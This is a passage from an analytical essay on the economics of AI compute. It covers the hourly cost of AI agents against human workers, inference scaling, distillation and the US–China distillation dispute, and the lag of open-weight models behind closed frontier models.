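hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon ÷ hours a person needs for that task

Ord took the costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the budget per task. The horizon at first grows at least in proportion to the budget, then levels off. The lowest hourly cost, which Ord calls the sweet spot, ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The models cost far more per hour near the end of their range. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the budget per task rose from about $10 to $240. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3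 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical use would fall further behind METR's trend. He noted that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from the price of o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

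A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion. On tasks that recent leading models completed near their time horizons, the tokens cost roughly 3% as much as a person doing the same work, and this ratio showed no upward trend across models. The time horizon doubled about every three months even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

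The two results differ because Ord used the maximum budget for any task rather than the cost of a typical task. On METR's chart, GPT-5 needs a budget of over $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, because some of the successes that raise its horizon are on much longer tasks. But when it succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. According to the reanalysis, Ord's method overstates the typical hourly cost by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model, and an error that varies so much could also create a false trend.

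The 3% figure counts only successful attempts, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks. Including failures raised the cost of o1 and o3 in particular, though costs still didn't trend upward. If half of all attempts fail and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, 3% becomes 6%, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. The reanalysis also had to estimate most costs from token counts and list prices, and METR ran the models with different supporting software.

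*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a separate comparison, found costs of the same order. Human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or 4% and 10% as much. People may still have to check the agents' work. The reanalysis is more convincing on the trend because it covers more models and measures what each task used.

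### Thinking harder and doing longer tasks

Inference bills can rise even if AI stays equally cheap relative to people, as Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model may use more tokens because it is doing a larger task or because it is thinking longer about a task of the same size.

Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for 3% of that, or $3.60. If a better model can do an eight-hour task with proportionally more tokens, it costs $28.80, which is still 3% of what the person would charge. But suppose the developer has to reach eight hours by using more inference on the old model. Greenblatt guesses that in some easily checked fields, eight times more inference might double the length of task a model can do. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, so the cost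 would rise 512-fold to $1,843, nearly twice the $960 that a person would charge.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so support for his view has to come from measurements like the 3% figure.

If models can do longer tasks for a steady fraction of what a person would cost, nearly every extra chip can do profitable work, and a company with ten times the chips can sell ten times as much work. If progress instead depends on longer thinking, the same chips produce fewer, more expensive results, which only some customers will buy.

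### One hard answer or a million

The price of a given result also falls after someone first achieves it. In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it falls by a factor of very roughly 5–10 a year. On its FrontierMath test of advanced mathematics, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025, but 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of that score fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips all contribute. In September, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* put the rate at about 13-fold a year.

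Epoch AI gives the example of software that costs $50,000 to build with the first model capable of building it. The table extends this example to a customer who needs a million jobs of that difficulty.

| Price fall per year | One job after two years | A million jobs after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $50 billion |
| 5-fold | $2,000 | $2 billion |
| 10-fold | $500 | $500 million |
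| 13-fold | about $300 | about $300 million |

Someone who needs one job done can often pay the price charged when a capability is new, and even Ord's $350 an hour is little for a valuable enough answer, but someone with a million jobs has to wait for prices to fall or use models on tasks well within their range, where the reanalysis finds them cheap. The falling prices Epoch AI reports therefore ease Ord's worry about lasting costs more than his worry about the first months after a breakthrough. The trend may also make cheaper models look more capable than they are, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Prices could fall more slowly if models can shrink only so far before they lose general ability.

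A large stock of chips can speed up even a single answer, which matters when the answer is needed quickly. Ord has studied swarms, in which many AI agents work on one problem at once. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance, but could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. If that pattern continued to 100 agents, they would take between a twenty-fifth and a ninth as long as one agent and use 4 to 11 times as many tokens. A developer with few chips could eventually get the same answer from one agent with fewer tokens, but a rival that could run all 100 at once would get it much sooner.

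## Whether followers can copy what large compute discovers

A developer can pay for long thinking once, rather than at every use, by training a model on the resulting answers. But anyone else who gets those answers can train on them too.

### Turning thinking into lasting ability

Ord describes a loop in which a developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers directly, and then repeats the process with the new model. Training one model on the output of a stronger or longer-thinking one is called distillation.

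DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero began as a neural network with random parameters. Given a board position, the network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and how likely the current player was to win. DeepMind combined it with a search that looked many moves ahead and consulted the network thousands of times. Two copies of this slower, stronger player played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the results of the games. The improved network guided a better search in the next 25,000 games.

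Within 36 hours the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol and was rated 3,739. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of the loop, at an estimated rating of 5,185. With the search switched off, the final network was still rated 3,055, a professional level.

These are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The 2,130 points between the two versions mean that the one with search would win roughly 200,000 games for each one it lost. Training had turned a random network into one that played at a professional level without search, but searching during a game still made it much stronger.

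Go suits this loop because its rules determine who has won. Language models' answers can be checked in a similar way in mathematics and programming, and Ord thinks the loop might work there but not elsewhere. He also suggests that it could stop producing improvements after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, take too long per round or require years of engineering. In October 2025 he knew of no lab that had made it work for language models, which he took as a reason for caution.

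DeepSeek has used parts of the loop. It fine-tuned R1 on answers from a model that had already learned to reason, and it merged specialist models into DeepSeek-V4. But R1 still wrote long chains of thought, so that fine-tuning taught the base model to think for longer rather than to need less thinking. The number of tokens needed for a given FrontierMath score has fallen steeply. A working loop would cause this, but so could better pre-training or ordinary RL.

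### Learning from a leader's answers

A follower doesn't have to repeat the whole training process. In principle, someone copying AlphaGo Zero could train a network on its final games and skip more than a thousand earlier rounds.

DeepSeek did something similar when it released R1. It fine-tuned smaller Qwen2.5 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had made, on text that R1 had written. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount at around 4 billion tokens and gives these scores:

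| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, the easiest of the three tests, but very little of it on GPQA, where guessing scores about 25%.

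The text itself is cheap. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000. Some developers have used far less text. In November 2024, before R1 came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes the project. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

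Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation could make a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but probably couldn't close it. It looked for cases where distilled models did well across many tests. The open-weight model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of the method. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

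A saving helps a follower catch up only if the leader doesn't get it too. In the earlier example of two labs with a tenfold difference in compute, suppose distillation makes the smaller lab's compute four times as effective and does nothing for the larger lab. The effective difference in compute falls to 2.5 times, and the larger lab's lead falls from 30 points to 12.

Distillation also takes time, because the follower has to wait for the leader's model and then train its own. If that training takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. The follower probably still needs to run large-scale RL itself, since a model learns some things only from its own trial and error.

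### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude. Even if all of these were output tokens, they would cost only $2 million at the October 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5.

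US officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. The more than 300 papers, patents and other documents Reuters examined show that the practice is widespread in China. They don't measure how much it improved the leading Chinese models, and several cases involve small models or old teachers such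 as GPT-4o.

Moonshot attributes the leap in its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, to original architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that Moonshot improved the model again in October, after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This is only weak evidence that Moonshot improved its models without distillation. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training, so the architecture can't account for the second improvement, and post-training is the stage at which a leader's answers are most useful. Moonshot could also have used answers that it or others had collected before Anthropic strengthened its defences. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and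 keeps using it.

Neither side has published the comparison that would settle the question, which is the same model trained with and without American output.

### Compute as research labour

Followers can copy a leader's answers only after the leader has learned how to produce them. Heim argued in the ChinaTalk interview that having more chips speeds up this research in two ways. A lab can run more experiments, which lead to more insights. And because AI models increasingly help engineers develop AI, a lab with ten times the compute has, in effect, ten times as many AI employees working on the next model.

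Ten times as many AI researchers won't necessarily make ten times as much progress. In the swarm results that Clark reported, adding agents to one problem improved results much less than proportionally. A lab can put its extra agents on separate problems, but their experiments also need chips.

In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from AI research labour were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The leader could then extend its lead even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. For example, a leader with ten times the follower's compute might make its methods 12 times as efficient each year while the follower's become 8 times as efficient. The leader's effective advantage would grow to 15 times after one year and about 22 times after two.

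Anthropic's figures suggest that the size of the final training run is a poor guide to how a lab uses a large stock of chips. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models of 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, but that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, DeepSeek-V4's pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations, so most of those Claude models took at most about ten times as many.

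AI labs use most of the compute they buy for experiments, according to Epoch AI. That favours labs with more chips, but it also gives followers more to gain from copying, because a method that took thousands of experiments to find may fit into a short description. Heim called new ideas "compute multipliers" and said people could pick them up at the right parties in San Francisco, even though the leading labs had stopped publishing many details. But copying hasn't removed the need for research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

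### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the capability lag of open-weight models fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It measured the lag from the release of the first public closed model with the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to the day the open-weight model's parameters came out. If expensive RL and research labour were pulling the leaders away, this lag should be growing.

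By 3 December 2026 the lag for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The usual figure of "three months" therefore includes a month of waiting for the next release. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, 12 days before it released the parameters, so the company was only 52 days behind.

Lags in cybersecurity are longer. The table adds results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from the UK AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

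| Test | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 |
| General index, Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 |
| General index, Raschka | December 2026 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | 2026 | 4–7 |
| Cybersecurity, Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 |

The last figure is based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160 when the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI published the comparison a week before K3.1 Pro appeared, so the lag may have shrunk since.

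Developers can make a lag look shorter by tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. Open models were 4–6 months behind on the public ones and 8–10 months behind on the private ones. In that analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, instead shows the gap narrowing from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. Whether the gap has narrowed since R1 therefore depends on which tests one trusts. Private tests and real work deserve more weight. When Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks.

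Leaders may also have stronger models that they haven't released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models. If a leader finishes a model two months before selling it, a measured lag of 64 days means a true lag of about four months, minus the time the follower spent preparing its own release. Withholding a model would also keep followers from training on its answers.

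Even so, the lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. By the formula in the first section, a follower with a tenth of the compute should be 12 to 20 months behind. Even if efficiency improves tenfold a year, a three-month lag corresponds to only a 1.8-fold gap in compute, and a nine-month lag, as on the private benchmarks, to a 5.6-fold gap. Followers are making up much of the difference in some other way, possibly through distillation, copied ideas or good engineering.

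### Amodei's forecast

Amodei forecast in January 2025 that several companies would be able to make good reasoning models only for a short time. Taken literally, that forecast was wrong. In October 2026, according to Willison, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Meta and Amazon were also releasing competing models.

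He was right that RL would become expensive, as DeepSeek's complaint about having too little compute suggests. K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, so its success offers little hope to the small developers that R1 had encouraged. But his forecast did not account for how much a follower could save by learning from the leaders. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. That description fits the evidence better than either a widening gap or convergence.

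The companies with the most chips also don't always come first. Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud companies, can buy American chips without an export licence. Its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, nearly three times as far behind as Moonshot's model had been a month earlier.
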